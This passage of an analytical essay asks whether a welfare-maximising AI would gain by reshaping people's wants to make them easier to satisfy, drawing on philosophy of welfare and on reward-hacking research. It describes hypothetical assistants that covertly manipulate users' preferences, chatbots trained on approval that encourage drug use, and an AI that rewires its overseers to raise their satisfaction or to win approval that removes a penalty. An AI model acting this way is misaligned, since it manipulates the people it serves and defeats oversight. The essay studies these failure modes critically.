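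A more direct test would give two groups of volunteers assistants that differed only in which want was easy to satisfy. One assistant might easily earn high ratings from people who liked soup, and the other from people who liked salad. After some weeks, the researchers would take the assistants away, wait, and ask people what they wanted to eat. Suppose each group had come to prefer the food its assistant could most easily supply, and this difference disappeared when training ignored ratings that followed a change of taste. The most likely explanation would then be how easy each want was to satisfy. Food preferences would be a fairly harmless subject for such a study. Williams and colleagues didn't use real people in their experiments, partly because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on live feedback is expensive, and partly because it might be unethical to expose people to the behaviour they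 were studying.

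## Does satisfying an induced want make anyone better off?

Suppose an assistant got volunteers to prefer soup because soup was easy to supply, and then supplied it every day. Under an objective that scores each day by the wants people have that day, this would count as a gain, but the volunteers might be no better off. Premise 5 is that nothing else in the objective counts against the change. A designer could make that premise false by adding a large enough penalty for such changes, but wouldn't need one if, on a correct account of welfare, satisfying a want the assistant had created didn't count as a gain.

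### Parfit's drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so you always can. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful either, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

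Parfit uses this example to argue against Summative theories, which add up fulfilled and frustrated desires, weighted by strength. He expects that you would prefer not to become addicted and would afterwards want to be cured. But these desires might be fairly weak, since the only drawbacks are disliking the thought of being addicted and having to carry the drug around. Suppose each morning's injection adds 10 points and your wish for a cure subtracts 2 points a day. You would gain 2,920 points a year, and a Summative theory would imply that Parfit had done you a favour. As with the iron atoms, the gain comes from a strong want and a plentiful supply of what satisfies it.

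Parfit finds this implausible. He also shows that ignoring any desire the person would rather not have doesn't solve the problem. A woman in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't dislike the state, it wouldn't be painful. A rule that ignored unwelcome desires would therefore imply that great pain wasn't bad for her, and an AI that followed it would have no reason to relieve her pain.

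Parfit's preferred solution is to count only "global" preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you already considered them when you formed that preference. The drug therefore makes your life worse, however many cravings you satisfy.

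### Coffee and the brand-new life

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends Summative theories and doubts that the drug case is possible as described. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. You want the injection while having it, so it must be pleasant. If it is also harmless, Heathwood can't see how the case differs from one where a friend introduces you to coffee, which you come to crave each morning and can always get. He thinks the word "addiction" distorts people's judgement of the case because it normally implies distress or harm.

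You would still wish you weren't addicted. Heathwood compares this to the case of someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures. She would do best to lose the aversion. If she can't, she should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion.

This reply weakens Parfit's example, but it depends on the injection being pleasant. An AI could also create wants whose fulfilment nobody would ever notice. Zinke suggests in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the AI could make people strongly want this to be so. They would never find out that it was true, so the comparison with coffee fails. According to a Summative theory that counted every desire, they would still be better off. Counting only desires about one's own life would exclude this case, but the AI could then make people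 want to have an even number of hairs.

The appeal to global preferences also has problems. Heathwood points out that if you considered each morning's injection as a whole, your desire for it would seem to be global too. A more serious problem in the case of AI is that Parfit assumes you would keep regretting the addiction, but an AI that could create the craving might also be able to remove the regret.

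Parfit discusses a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, neither of which he would regret. He concludes that staying in would give him the better evening if he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone out. An AI that followed this rule could improve an addict's life by making him very glad to be an addict.

Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion. He imagines a billionaire who offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. A drug would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and you would end up with far more of your desires fulfilled. Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting, but he says he would refuse and doesn't think refusing would be irrational. If he is right, a change could score higher on a correct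 welfare function even though people would have good reason to turn it down.

We could instead judge both lives by the desires you actually have. If you refuse the new life, it is worse by that standard. But if you accept it, the new desires become your actual ones, and the new life is better by the same standard. An AI that changed people first and applied the standard afterwards would nearly always conclude that it had helped them.

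People's views about their whole lives can also change without any drug. Parfit would prefer fifty excellent years to an indefinitely long life that was barely worth living, although on a Summative theory the long life is better if it is long enough. Heathwood answers with a series of lives, each of which seems better than the one before because it is twice as long and about 95% as good per year. After 60 steps, a year would be about 5% as good as at the start, and someone who had agreed to every step would have trouble defending a preference for the original fifty years. An AI could use such a series to reverse someone's global preference without saying anything false.

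### The fox and the grapes

An AI could also change what people want by limiting what they can have. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* uses the fable to question utilitarianism. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, which is now the standard term.

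The robot in the Overcooked example exploited the same process when it blocked the plates. The player was no worse off without them, judged by her new taste for onions.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum brought the problem to the study of poverty and the position of women. A woman who has never had enough food, any schooling or a say in her household's decisions may learn to want only what she can get, and may tell an interviewer that she is content. If her welfare is the satisfaction of her wants, a school would do little for her, and a government might do more good by helping richer people who feel disappointed. Sen and Nussbaum propose looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished. Unlike that government, an AI that relied on ratings would put people who had learned to expect little first, if satisfying them took fewer resources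 than satisfying anyone else.

Elster distinguishes unconscious adaptation, like the fox's, from character planning, in which someone deliberately changes her own desires. He objects to the unconscious kind because it undermines autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but thinks Elster doesn't adequately explain why. He argues that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that the true explanation of his preference is one he is necessarily unaware of. Unlike someone who plans her character, the fox hasn't decided for himself what to want.

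In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) distinguishes the two by the preferences a person ends up with. Character planning leaves her with a coherent set, because she can change her reasons for ranking things as well as the ranking itself. In sour grapes, the fox downgrades one bunch of grapes without rethinking what makes grapes good.

On Colburn's account, Alice's assistant undermines her autonomy if its soothing messages work only while she doesn't know why it chose them. A designer could test this by telling her why and seeing whether she still wanted burgers. But Colburn also mentions someone who has failed to change his own character openly and so chooses to have an expert change his preferences covertly. An AI might offer this service to someone who wanted to lose the desire for cigarettes.

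Colburn's test is about autonomy, however, and an assistant that fails it may still raise Alice's welfare. Under a desire theory, losing autonomy lowers her welfare only if she wants to be autonomous, and under hedonism, only if it makes her feel worse.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismiss as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person, on reflection, approves of having the preference. If the fox thought the matter over and was glad to have lost interest in grapes, he would have no reason to try to want them again. One attraction of this test is that a poor woman who values the life she has made doesn't have to justify it to philosophers.

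Bruckner acknowledges that the right kind of reflection is hard to define. People can reflect and still endorse something irrational, but requiring them to know every relevant fact would demand too much. His test also has the same weakness as Russell's meta-preferences, because an AI might change how Alice appraises her own preferences, which the vine can't do to the fox.

### Wants that producers create

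In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist Galbraith (1958) criticised the view that rich countries urgently need to produce more goods. That view assumes that consumers urgently want those goods. He argued that producers can't justify making more goods by appealing to wants they induced themselves.

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, everyone should applaud his search for the goods. But if he had cultivated them himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better to have fewer demons. Galbraith thinks production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. Since a hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him he needs food, Galbraith infers that a want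 which depends on advertising can't be very urgent. He concludes that people may be no better off when a society produces more, because the extra production also creates more wants to satisfy.

If that conclusion applied to AI, an assistant that created a want and then satisfied it might leave no one better off. In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), the economist Friedrich Hayek rejected that reasoning. He accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that this made learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, his own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy poetry. If learned wants didn't matter, he argued, all literature, music and painting would be of little value.

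Any welfare function that ignores induced wants altogether faces a convincing objection. If an AI tutor taught a child to love reading, the function would not count the pleasure she took in books for the rest of her life.

Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted. He thought no producer could, because consumers can choose between competing offers. Even if each person were exposed to only one producer, he expected the example of other people to offset that producer's influence.

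An AI could remove both safeguards. If Alice's assistant chooses what she reads and buys, she may never see a competing offer. If her friends use the same assistant, their example may push her in the same direction. Premise 2 assumes that the AI has the power Hayek thought producers lacked, so we can't cite him in defence of the wants the AI creates.

He also doesn't explain why deliberate control should make a want less valuable. If a teacher always succeeded in giving her pupils a love of Austen, she would have determined what they wanted, but they would presumably enjoy the novels just as much. The difference between her and the AI in the argument may be that she chose Austen because she thought the novels were worth loving, whereas the AI would choose whatever was easiest to supply.

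### The case for changing wants

Some people spend years learning to want less. Elster begins his chapter with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist who gives up a desire aims to see through the desire itself without having to believe anything false about what he wanted.

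Therapy provides a more ordinary example. A therapist treating a man who feels compelled to check his front door forty times a night tries to weaken the compulsion, because a better lock wouldn't help him much. People benefit from acquired tastes too. Heathwood describes someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she tried it. It would be odd to insist that her usual food, which barely excites her, is better for her because she wants it now.

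Zinke adds cases in which nobody can satisfy the existing wants. Ann, a teenager, longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve. Zinke thinks her parents should encourage other interests, such as painting, sport or perhaps punk music. Later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, and her fiancé wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both and won't go separately, so a friend who wanted to satisfy both of them would have to change at least one of their minds.

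These cases suggest a more general argument. If only satisfaction matters, no want has any value apart from the satisfaction it brings, so anyone should be willing to replace a want with one that brings more. Zinke takes this reasoning to its extreme by imagining a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. Before it began, the machine could even remove any objection to being altered. Zinke finds it counterintuitive that people should be morally obliged to plug in, though she accepts that some readers won't share this intuition.

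She suggests, as an example, that the AI could avoid this result by satisfying the preferences people already have and changing them only if satisfying them is impossible. This rule would make the AI in the iron-atoms story look for X. But it would apparently let the booking chatbot talk a traveller out of his trip whenever its booking tool failed. The rule's effect would therefore depend heavily on how hard the AI had to try before it could treat a want as impossible to satisfy.

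Zinke also doubts that anyone who values only preference satisfaction could justify the rule, because nothing in that view gives existing preferences priority. The reason for the rule seems to be respect for people's autonomy or identity, neither of which has value in itself on that view.

### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, changes the new desire to one for scientific knowledge, so that nobody can object to the pill just because the new life is shabby. In this version, Arneson would leave Sam and spend most of his time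 happily reading. He would have had a very good life without the pill, but with it he would be even happier and have more of his desires satisfied, without being deceived about anything.

If only satisfaction matters, he should take it. St. Jules points out that, leaving aside the effects on others and on trust, most utilitarian views imply that other people should in principle force him to take it if he refuses. The philosopher John Rawls objected that such views turn people into "bare persons", who would give up any attachment or loyalty for a more satisfying life.

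St. Jules rejects a possible objection that Arneson is being short-sighted in refusing the pill, like a smoker who ignores the interests of his future self. The comparison fails, on this view, because the smoker will have a future self who wants healthy lungs, while Arneson won't have a future self who wants to read all day unless he takes the pill, so refusing it neglects no such future self.

Another response is that the two lives are too different to compare. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that we would then also have no reason, for the friend's sake, to stop someone from slipping him the pill.

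St. Jules takes an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the final tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot on Earth. Her career preference would be equally satisfied either way, but Dorsey thinks becoming an astronaut would be better for her. If he is right, a want she already has and can fulfil has some claim to priority over one the pill would create. Ann's wish to be a pop star has a weaker claim, because she can't fulfil it.

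St. Jules concludes that a better account would favour satisfying people's preferences but be neutral about creating new preferences to satisfy. He calls this a preference-affecting view. It differs from antifrustrationism because an AI that neglects a want is still at fault if it erases that want. It also allows for the Buddhist, who already wants fewer desires, and for someone who would suffer so badly without the pill that he would wish he had taken it.

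The pill case is more persuasive about marriages than about food preferences. Arneson would lose people he loves, which explains much of the resistance to the pill. The volunteers whose assistants taught them to prefer soup may never have cared much about salad, in which case they lost very little. A welfare function that protected every existing preference equally would give too much weight to trivial ones.

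### Alice's burgers under each account of welfare

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose Alice's assistant soothes her for three evenings and then brings her a burger every night. She enjoys the burgers far more than she enjoyed healthy dinners, and she never regrets the change. Her health gets slightly worse, but not enough to spoil her pleasure.

| Account of welfare | Has the assistant made her better off? | A cost of accepting the account |
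|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | A pleasant illusion is as good as the real thing |
| Sum of fulfilled desires | Yes | Parfit's drug is a benefit |
| Preferences about her whole life | Only if it changed those too | It is unclear which preferences count |
| Fully informed preferences | Depends on how it soothed her | Any well-informed want counts, however strange |
| Objective list | No, if health and freedom from manipulation are on the list | Someone has to write the list |
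| Hybrid of list and desires | No, unless enjoying burgers is on the list | Someone still has to write the list |
| Preference-affecting view | No | Many acquired tastes earn no credit |

Hedonism rules out any benefit from Parfit's drug as he describes it, because the injections bring no pleasure. It doesn't rule out a benefit to Alice, who enjoys her burgers. An AI that maximised pleasure would ignore whether people's wants matched the facts about dinosaurs, but it would still look for wants that were pleasant to satisfy and took few resources.

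Suppose the assistant calmed Alice by hiding the risk to her heart. On the fully informed account, the burgers haven't made her better off if she would want healthy dinners again once she knew about the risk. But if she knows about it and no longer cares, her new preference counts. Parfit borrows an example from Rawls of a man who could make great progress in applied mathematics but, knowing this, prefers to count blades of grass. If welfare depends only on informed preferences, counting grass could be the best life for him. An AI could therefore create people who wanted to count grass, tell them everything, and claim to have given them excellent lives.

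An objective list can avoid this conclusion. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for people include being deceived or manipulated, so on his list the assistant could make Alice worse off by manipulating her, even if her health never suffered. The designer would have to decide how heavily to weigh the manipulation against her enjoyment of dinner.

On the preference-affecting view, which doesn't need a list, Alice's new enthusiasm for burgers can't make up for the assistant's failure to help her eat well, as she wanted. But applied strictly, the view also gives no credit for a cuisine she had no wish to try, even if she would have loved it. St. Jules considers a compromise that gives new wants some credit, so that only a large enough gain would justify replacing an old one, but he rejects it as still imposing too much on people. The compromise would also restore an AI's original incentive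 to replace an old want whenever the new one was easy enough to satisfy.

Objective lists and preference-affecting views protect Alice best, but they require giving up premise 1, because on either view her welfare doesn't depend only on the wants she has at the time. The hybrid account protects her less, because the AI would gain by getting her to want whichever listed good was easiest to provide.

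## Would an accurate model of human welfare rule it out?

Most people would object to an assistant that talked them into liking burgers because burgers were easy to order. A designer might argue that an accurate enough model of human welfare would include that objection, so changing people's wants would score badly. Premise 5, that nothing else in the objective counts against the change, would then be false.

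Whether this works depends on how the model includes the objection. The AI might only have the information that people don't want to be altered. Its welfare function might also give weight to people's wants about their own wants, or it might penalise only changes that come about in an unacceptable way.

### Knowing what people mean

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacks a family of stories much like the one about iron atoms. In one, a machine built to maximise human happiness rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent if it has the same idea. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable should also be clever enough to see that people who asked for happiness did not mean this.

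Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which an AI that has reached a conclusion can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when its programmers protest. He thinks a superintelligence couldn't coherently treat its conclusions as beyond doubt, because it would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its searches have to be cut short. He predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh a great deal of context at once, as human brains do.

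The usual reply is that an AI can know what people mean without being built to pursue it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response to Loosemore, describes an AI that admits it is fallible and tries to make people happy. Just before it forces them to be happy forever, it notices that they are very unhappy. This hardly changes what it does, because its goal is their happiness, not what its programmers had in mind. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a comparison from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

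The reply is correct about the iron atoms. The AI in that story correctly calculated that altering the programmer would score 60 and leaving him alone would score 20. If it doubted its reasoning, it would check the calculation again. Loosemore's argument works better against an AI that aims to do what its programmers meant but has misread them. That AI has a reason to treat their protests as evidence that it is mistaken, as Russell's uncertain machine does.

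Loosemore also discusses "checking code", a part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first.

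Yudkowsky and Loosemore describe different designs. In Yudkowsky's example, satisfaction is a score, so the AI gains by raising it by any means available. Loosemore's AI must get permission before it acts, however high the action would score. That is an improvement, but the AI will normally have talked to the programmers for months before it asks. If the check doesn't cover those conversations, the AI could use them to make the programmers more likely to agree.

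Loosemore's preferred design, in which many weak constraints jointly guide the system, has a similar weakness. He expects it to depend much less on any single statement of the goal. But if the constraints concern what people enjoy, approve of, ask for and complain about, changing a person could make all four easier to satisfy at once.

### Systems that learn from human judgements

The reply to Loosemore was written when many people expected programmers to write an AI's goal before the AI understood much about people. Developers of language models do roughly the reverse. They first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value, and then train it to behave as they want.

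Barnett argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and would do so when asked. Designers could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a welfare function. He claims that specifying an adequate function, which MIRI had presented as a hard problem in its own right, now looks easier. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human welfare.

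Yudkowsky answered that the hard part is getting the right thing into a superintelligence's preferences, and that he had never expected it to have trouble predicting what people would give a thumbs-up. Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to telling an AI to dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, which is also a short instruction but one few people would trust. A defender of Barnett thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone would lack context and think more slowly than the AI, while a language model built into the system would have the same knowledge as the rest of it. One commenter accepted that current models care about human preferences but doubted whether they still would under much stronger optimisation.

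Whether an accurate model of human welfare would rule out making people's wants easier to satisfy depends largely on what the designer asks it. If he asks whether it is good to soothe Alice into giving up her diet so that she rates her dinners higher, the answer will probably be no. If he describes Alice a month later, contentedly eating burgers, and asks whether she is getting what she wants, the answer may be yes, and that would be correct. A designer who accepts premise 1 would ask only the second question.

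Training can also make a model behave badly even when it can judge correctly what is right. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots would presumably have answered, if asked, that encouraging drug use is wrong, yet training on users' approval taught them to encourage it. They might have behaved better if training had instead rewarded them according to their own assessment of users' welfare.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes the less demanding aim of building systems that follow instructions safely. These can tolerate more error in their motivations than systems that pursue long-term outcomes of their own, which could go wrong through small flaws. They mainly need to be motivated to reject options for rogue behaviour. Such an assistant wouldn't need to know exactly how good Alice's life was, as long as it reliably refused to alter her for points. Its designers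 would still have to decide what counts as altering her.

### Wants about wants

A welfare function could also count people's objections directly. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people can endorse or reject their own desires. *Recognising the importance of preference change* gives the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't. It distinguishes wanting to have certain preferences from wanting to acquire them in certain ways. Alice might be delighted to end up loving vegetables but still object to someone hypnotising her into it. A 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act also restricted methods, prohibiting AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways.

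The designer then has to decide how much these wants should count. The same paper cautions that a weak want about one's wants shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. A man who loves football but faintly wishes he preferred opera should still get to watch football. So these wants can have only limited weight, and a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh them.

Suppose changing Alice's tastes would raise her score by 8 points a year, but she objects. The table shows the net gain under three ways of counting her objection. In the last column, the AI gets her to approve of the change after five years.

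| Years the AI plans for | Deduct 400 once | Deduct 10 every year | Deduct 10 a year until she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −360 | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | −320 | −20 | 30 |
| 50 | 0 | −100 | 350 |
| 60 | 80 | −120 | 430 |

The single deduction cancels the gain at 50 years, and after that the change produces a net gain. Raising the deduction would only postpone that, as it did in Bob's case. The designer could have the AI give each year 2% less weight than the year before. All the future gains would then add up to no more than 400, however many years the AI counted, so the single deduction would be enough to cancel them. But with a 1% discount, they could add up to 800, and the deduction would be too small. A heavy discount would also make the AI give little weight to harms that arrive late.

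An annual deduction of 10 offsets each year's gain, so the change produces no net gain while Alice continues to object. Under premise 1, though, whether she counts as objecting in a given year depends on her view that year, so the deduction stops once the AI has made her glad of the change.

Counting Alice's objection also gives the AI a new reason to influence her. If the function ignored second-order wants, the AI would gain nothing by changing what she thought of her own tastes. Because this function adds 10 points a year when her disapproval is removed, the AI has an incentive to change both what she likes and how she feels about having been changed. To prevent this, the designer would have to count the original Alice's objection forever, and so give up premise 1 for that want.

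Neither kind of deduction protects someone who has no objection yet. A child born next year will have no second-order wants for some time, so an AI could shape her tastes from the start without violating any. It could also shape her second-order wants as they formed.

Learning what people want their wants to be is also difficult. Alice asked her assistant to refuse to order her unhealthy food and later told it to order some. She may care most about her health and have given in to temptation, or she may prefer burgers and have made the first request in a moment of fear. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't work out both what someone prefers and how rational she is without making normative assumptions. Without such assumptions, even a complete record of Alice's behaviour wouldn't show which explanation is right.

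The designer could avoid this weighing by forbidding any change that a person objects to. Yudkowsky pointed out that an absolute ban on changing wants would rule out conversation, and limiting the ban to unwelcome changes doesn't entirely solve the problem. Nearly anything the assistant says has a small chance of changing Alice in a way she wouldn't have chosen. If an unwelcome change counts as infinitely bad, so does even a one-in-a-million chance of it, and the assistant should say nothing.

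The designer might therefore forbid only messages with more than a 1% chance of causing an unwelcome change. The assistant could then send a hundred messages with a 0.9% chance each. If the chances were independent, it would have about a 60% chance of causing such a change in her. A limit on the total risk over the whole relationship would prevent this, provided the AI could estimate the risk honestly.

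It also isn't obviously a mistake for a welfare function to let a large gain outweigh an objection. If Alice's life would really be 8 points better every year for sixty years, a defender of the function might say that she should put up with one unwelcome change. An accurate welfare function would rule out changes that left people worse off, but it might recommend some changes that people would refuse, like the billionaire's offer.

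### Changes people make for themselves

None of these deductions alone distinguishes soothing Alice out of her diet from teaching her to cook. Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* distinguishes such cases by how the change comes about. She argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

Legitimacy, in this sense, depends on how someone came to hold a value, not on what the value is. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love jazz. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only after joining a cult that venerates it and wins over its members with psychological pressure and drugs. We can object to what happened to Elsa without deciding whether it is good to love jazz.

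Ammann suggests that the main difference is self-determination. Daniel chose to start, and he could have slowed down, stopped or tried something else at any point. The cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do any of these. A third case, in which a recommender system kept showing someone jazz videos until he became obsessed, falls between the two. Nobody coerced him, but he began with no interest in jazz, and the company's commercial aims shaped what he saw.

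A welfare function based on this criterion could deduct points for Elsa's conversion but not for Daniel's. Under it, Alice's assistant could talk to her and teach her to cook. The soothing messages would probably count as illegitimate, since she could hardly redirect a process she didn't know was under way.

The second half of Ammann's claim is that an AI mustn't block legitimate change, so it can't simply keep people as they are. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". Once people express what they value as an explicit measure, such as an average grade, they think less about what it leaves out, such as curiosity, and so have fewer chances to discover that it was incomplete. An AI that sorted job applications by a firm's existing criteria would be better than a recruiter at finding candidates who fit, but more likely to pass over the unusual candidate who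 might have changed the recruiter's mind about what to look for. A welfare function is also an explicit measure, so an AI that optimised it strongly could have this effect on a whole population.

Self-determination is a hard criterion to apply. Antidepressants can chemically change what someone cares about, and people who are too depressed to direct much of anything may benefit from them most. Choosing to take the pills seems to make the change legitimate, but that is less clear if the pills unexpectedly affect their personality. Young children can't direct the formation of their own values, and Ammann names parenting and education as cases she still has to address in her account.

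Some changes are worth making even though nobody can stop halfway, just as it can be worth crossing a bridge on which it is dangerous to pause. Ammann accepts that her criterion would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. But she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

A strong optimiser could also meet the criterion and still choose people's wants for them. Suppose Daniel would happily explore any of twenty kinds of music, and his assistant mentions only jazz because it has free access to a large jazz archive. Daniel directs every step after that and can stop whenever he likes, but the assistant has chosen his new taste because jazz is free to provide. The function would penalise this only if it depended on why the assistant suggested jazz, as well as on what Daniel did next.

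If an AI can steer people only towards tastes they would willingly grow into, the argument's conclusion is still true, but it is much less alarming than the iron atoms. The danger is greater when the AI can affect whether someone wants to stop, because being free to leave does little to protect a person if the AI can remove her wish to leave.

### A welfare function that is slightly wrong

Even if the designer settles all of this and trains a welfare function on human judgements, the function will contain errors, and optimising for it changes which errors matter.

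Suppose leaving people alone is worth 50 points, and the function scores it correctly. Every way of altering them is worth 20, but the function has no data on altered people, so its estimates for these plans are scattered around 20 with a standard deviation of 10. The AI will choose an altering plan only if the function overrates it by more than 30 points, which happens to about one plan in 740. If the AI considers ten such plans, it has about a 1% chance of finding one that seems better than leaving people alone. With 100 plans the chance is 13%, and with 1,000 it is 74%. The chance rises because the AI searches more plans, even though the function is as accurate as before, and the plan it finds is still worth 20.

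Errors in the other direction do much less harm here. If the function underrates some way of altering people, the AI just ignores it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in the training of language models. Early in training, a high score from a learned reward function usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward function's training data, where the score stops tracking quality. The paper also argues that such functions compress many human concerns into a single number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. It hypothesises that models learn to exploit "the dimensions where the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the actual task."

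More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much true reward a system can gain by optimising a reward function learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. Let M be the number of comparisons. Let B be a budget for how far the system's answers may depart from those of the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The attainable gain is roughly proportional to

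√min(log M, B)

so whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%. If the budget grows faster than log M, the extra optimisation has no further information to draw on and may exploit the function's errors instead. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which true reward rose as the system moved away from the original model and then declined.

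Aouad and colleagues tested their formula using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on the results. The formula fitted closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. But the judge's standards never changed, so the experiment is evidence about over-optimisation and not about an AI that changes its judges' standards.

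Their theoretical model bears more directly on altered people. In it, the data provide no information about an answer that appears in no comparison, so that answer's expected true reward is only average, however highly the learned function rates it. This is partly because the model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas a real welfare function can generalise from similar cases.

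A learned welfare function could generalise especially badly to altered people. Among the people in the training data, those who say they are satisfied, regret nothing and approve of their own tastes are usually doing well. Someone whom an AI had engineered to want iron atoms would show all three signs, so a function that had learned to treat them as evidence of welfare would overrate him. Collecting more judgements wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake, because if the designer asked altered people for comparisons, they would favour what had happened to them.

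The designer could limit how far the AI departs from familiar behaviour, as the budget in the formula does, but that budget is an average over all prompts. If the AI exploited only 2% of users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do, a large departure with those users would add only a fiftieth of its size to the average. The budget also measures changes in what the AI says, and even a small change could have a large effect on someone who talks to it every day.

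Scoring unfamiliar outcomes pessimistically is more promising. Suppose the function in the earlier example deducted 20 points, or two standard deviations, from its estimate for any altered person. A plan would then have to be overrated by more than 50 points to be chosen, and the chance of finding one among 1,000 plans would fall from 74% to about 0.03%. This works only if the function includes an accurate measure of how unreliable its estimates are. The deduction would also count against unfamiliar changes that people chose for themselves, so a very pessimistic AI might keep people as they are, which is what Ammann fears.

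### What the function would need

The original argument compared K, the best total without a change, with K + S − C, where S is the saving from an easier want and C is the cost of producing it. A welfare function that counts against the change subtracts a deduction, D. If the function also overrates the result by an amount e, the AI sees a total of

K + S − C − D + e

and prefers to leave people alone only if

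D > S − C + e

This must hold for every unacceptable change the AI can produce, over every period it might plan for. A fixed deduction fails when S grows with time and has no upper limit. An annual deduction of 10 points is enough to prevent a change that gains 8 if the function is accurate, but if the function overrates Alice's new life by 3 points a year, the AI gains 1 point a year by changing her. A strict limit on what the AI may do avoids the comparison, but the designer must still define the limit, and the AI must be able to tell when it is about to break that limit.

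The deduction also has to stay the same when the altered person approves of the change, or the AI will gain by securing her approval. It has to be small or absent for changes like Daniel's, or the AI will block them. Training also has to produce a system that acts on the function, and the reply to Loosemore still applies to that requirement.

A function that met these conditions would make premise 5 false. It could count people's present wants in most matters, but wants that the AI had produced couldn't count towards whether producing them was acceptable.

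## Judging outcomes by wants the AI did not shape

To stop induced wants from counting in the AI's favour, a designer could drop premise 1, that the objective scores each outcome by the wants people have when it occurs. The AI could still make Alice love burgers, but her new enthusiasm would not raise its score. The designer would then have to decide whose wants, or which version of Alice's, to score outcomes by.

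### The two calculators

After the iron atoms example in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the arithmetic calculator works out 2 + 3, while the self-predicting calculator works out what it will itself display. The arithmetic calculator is right only if it displays 5, but the self-predicting one could display 5, 7 or 400 and be right each time, because displaying a number makes it the correct answer.

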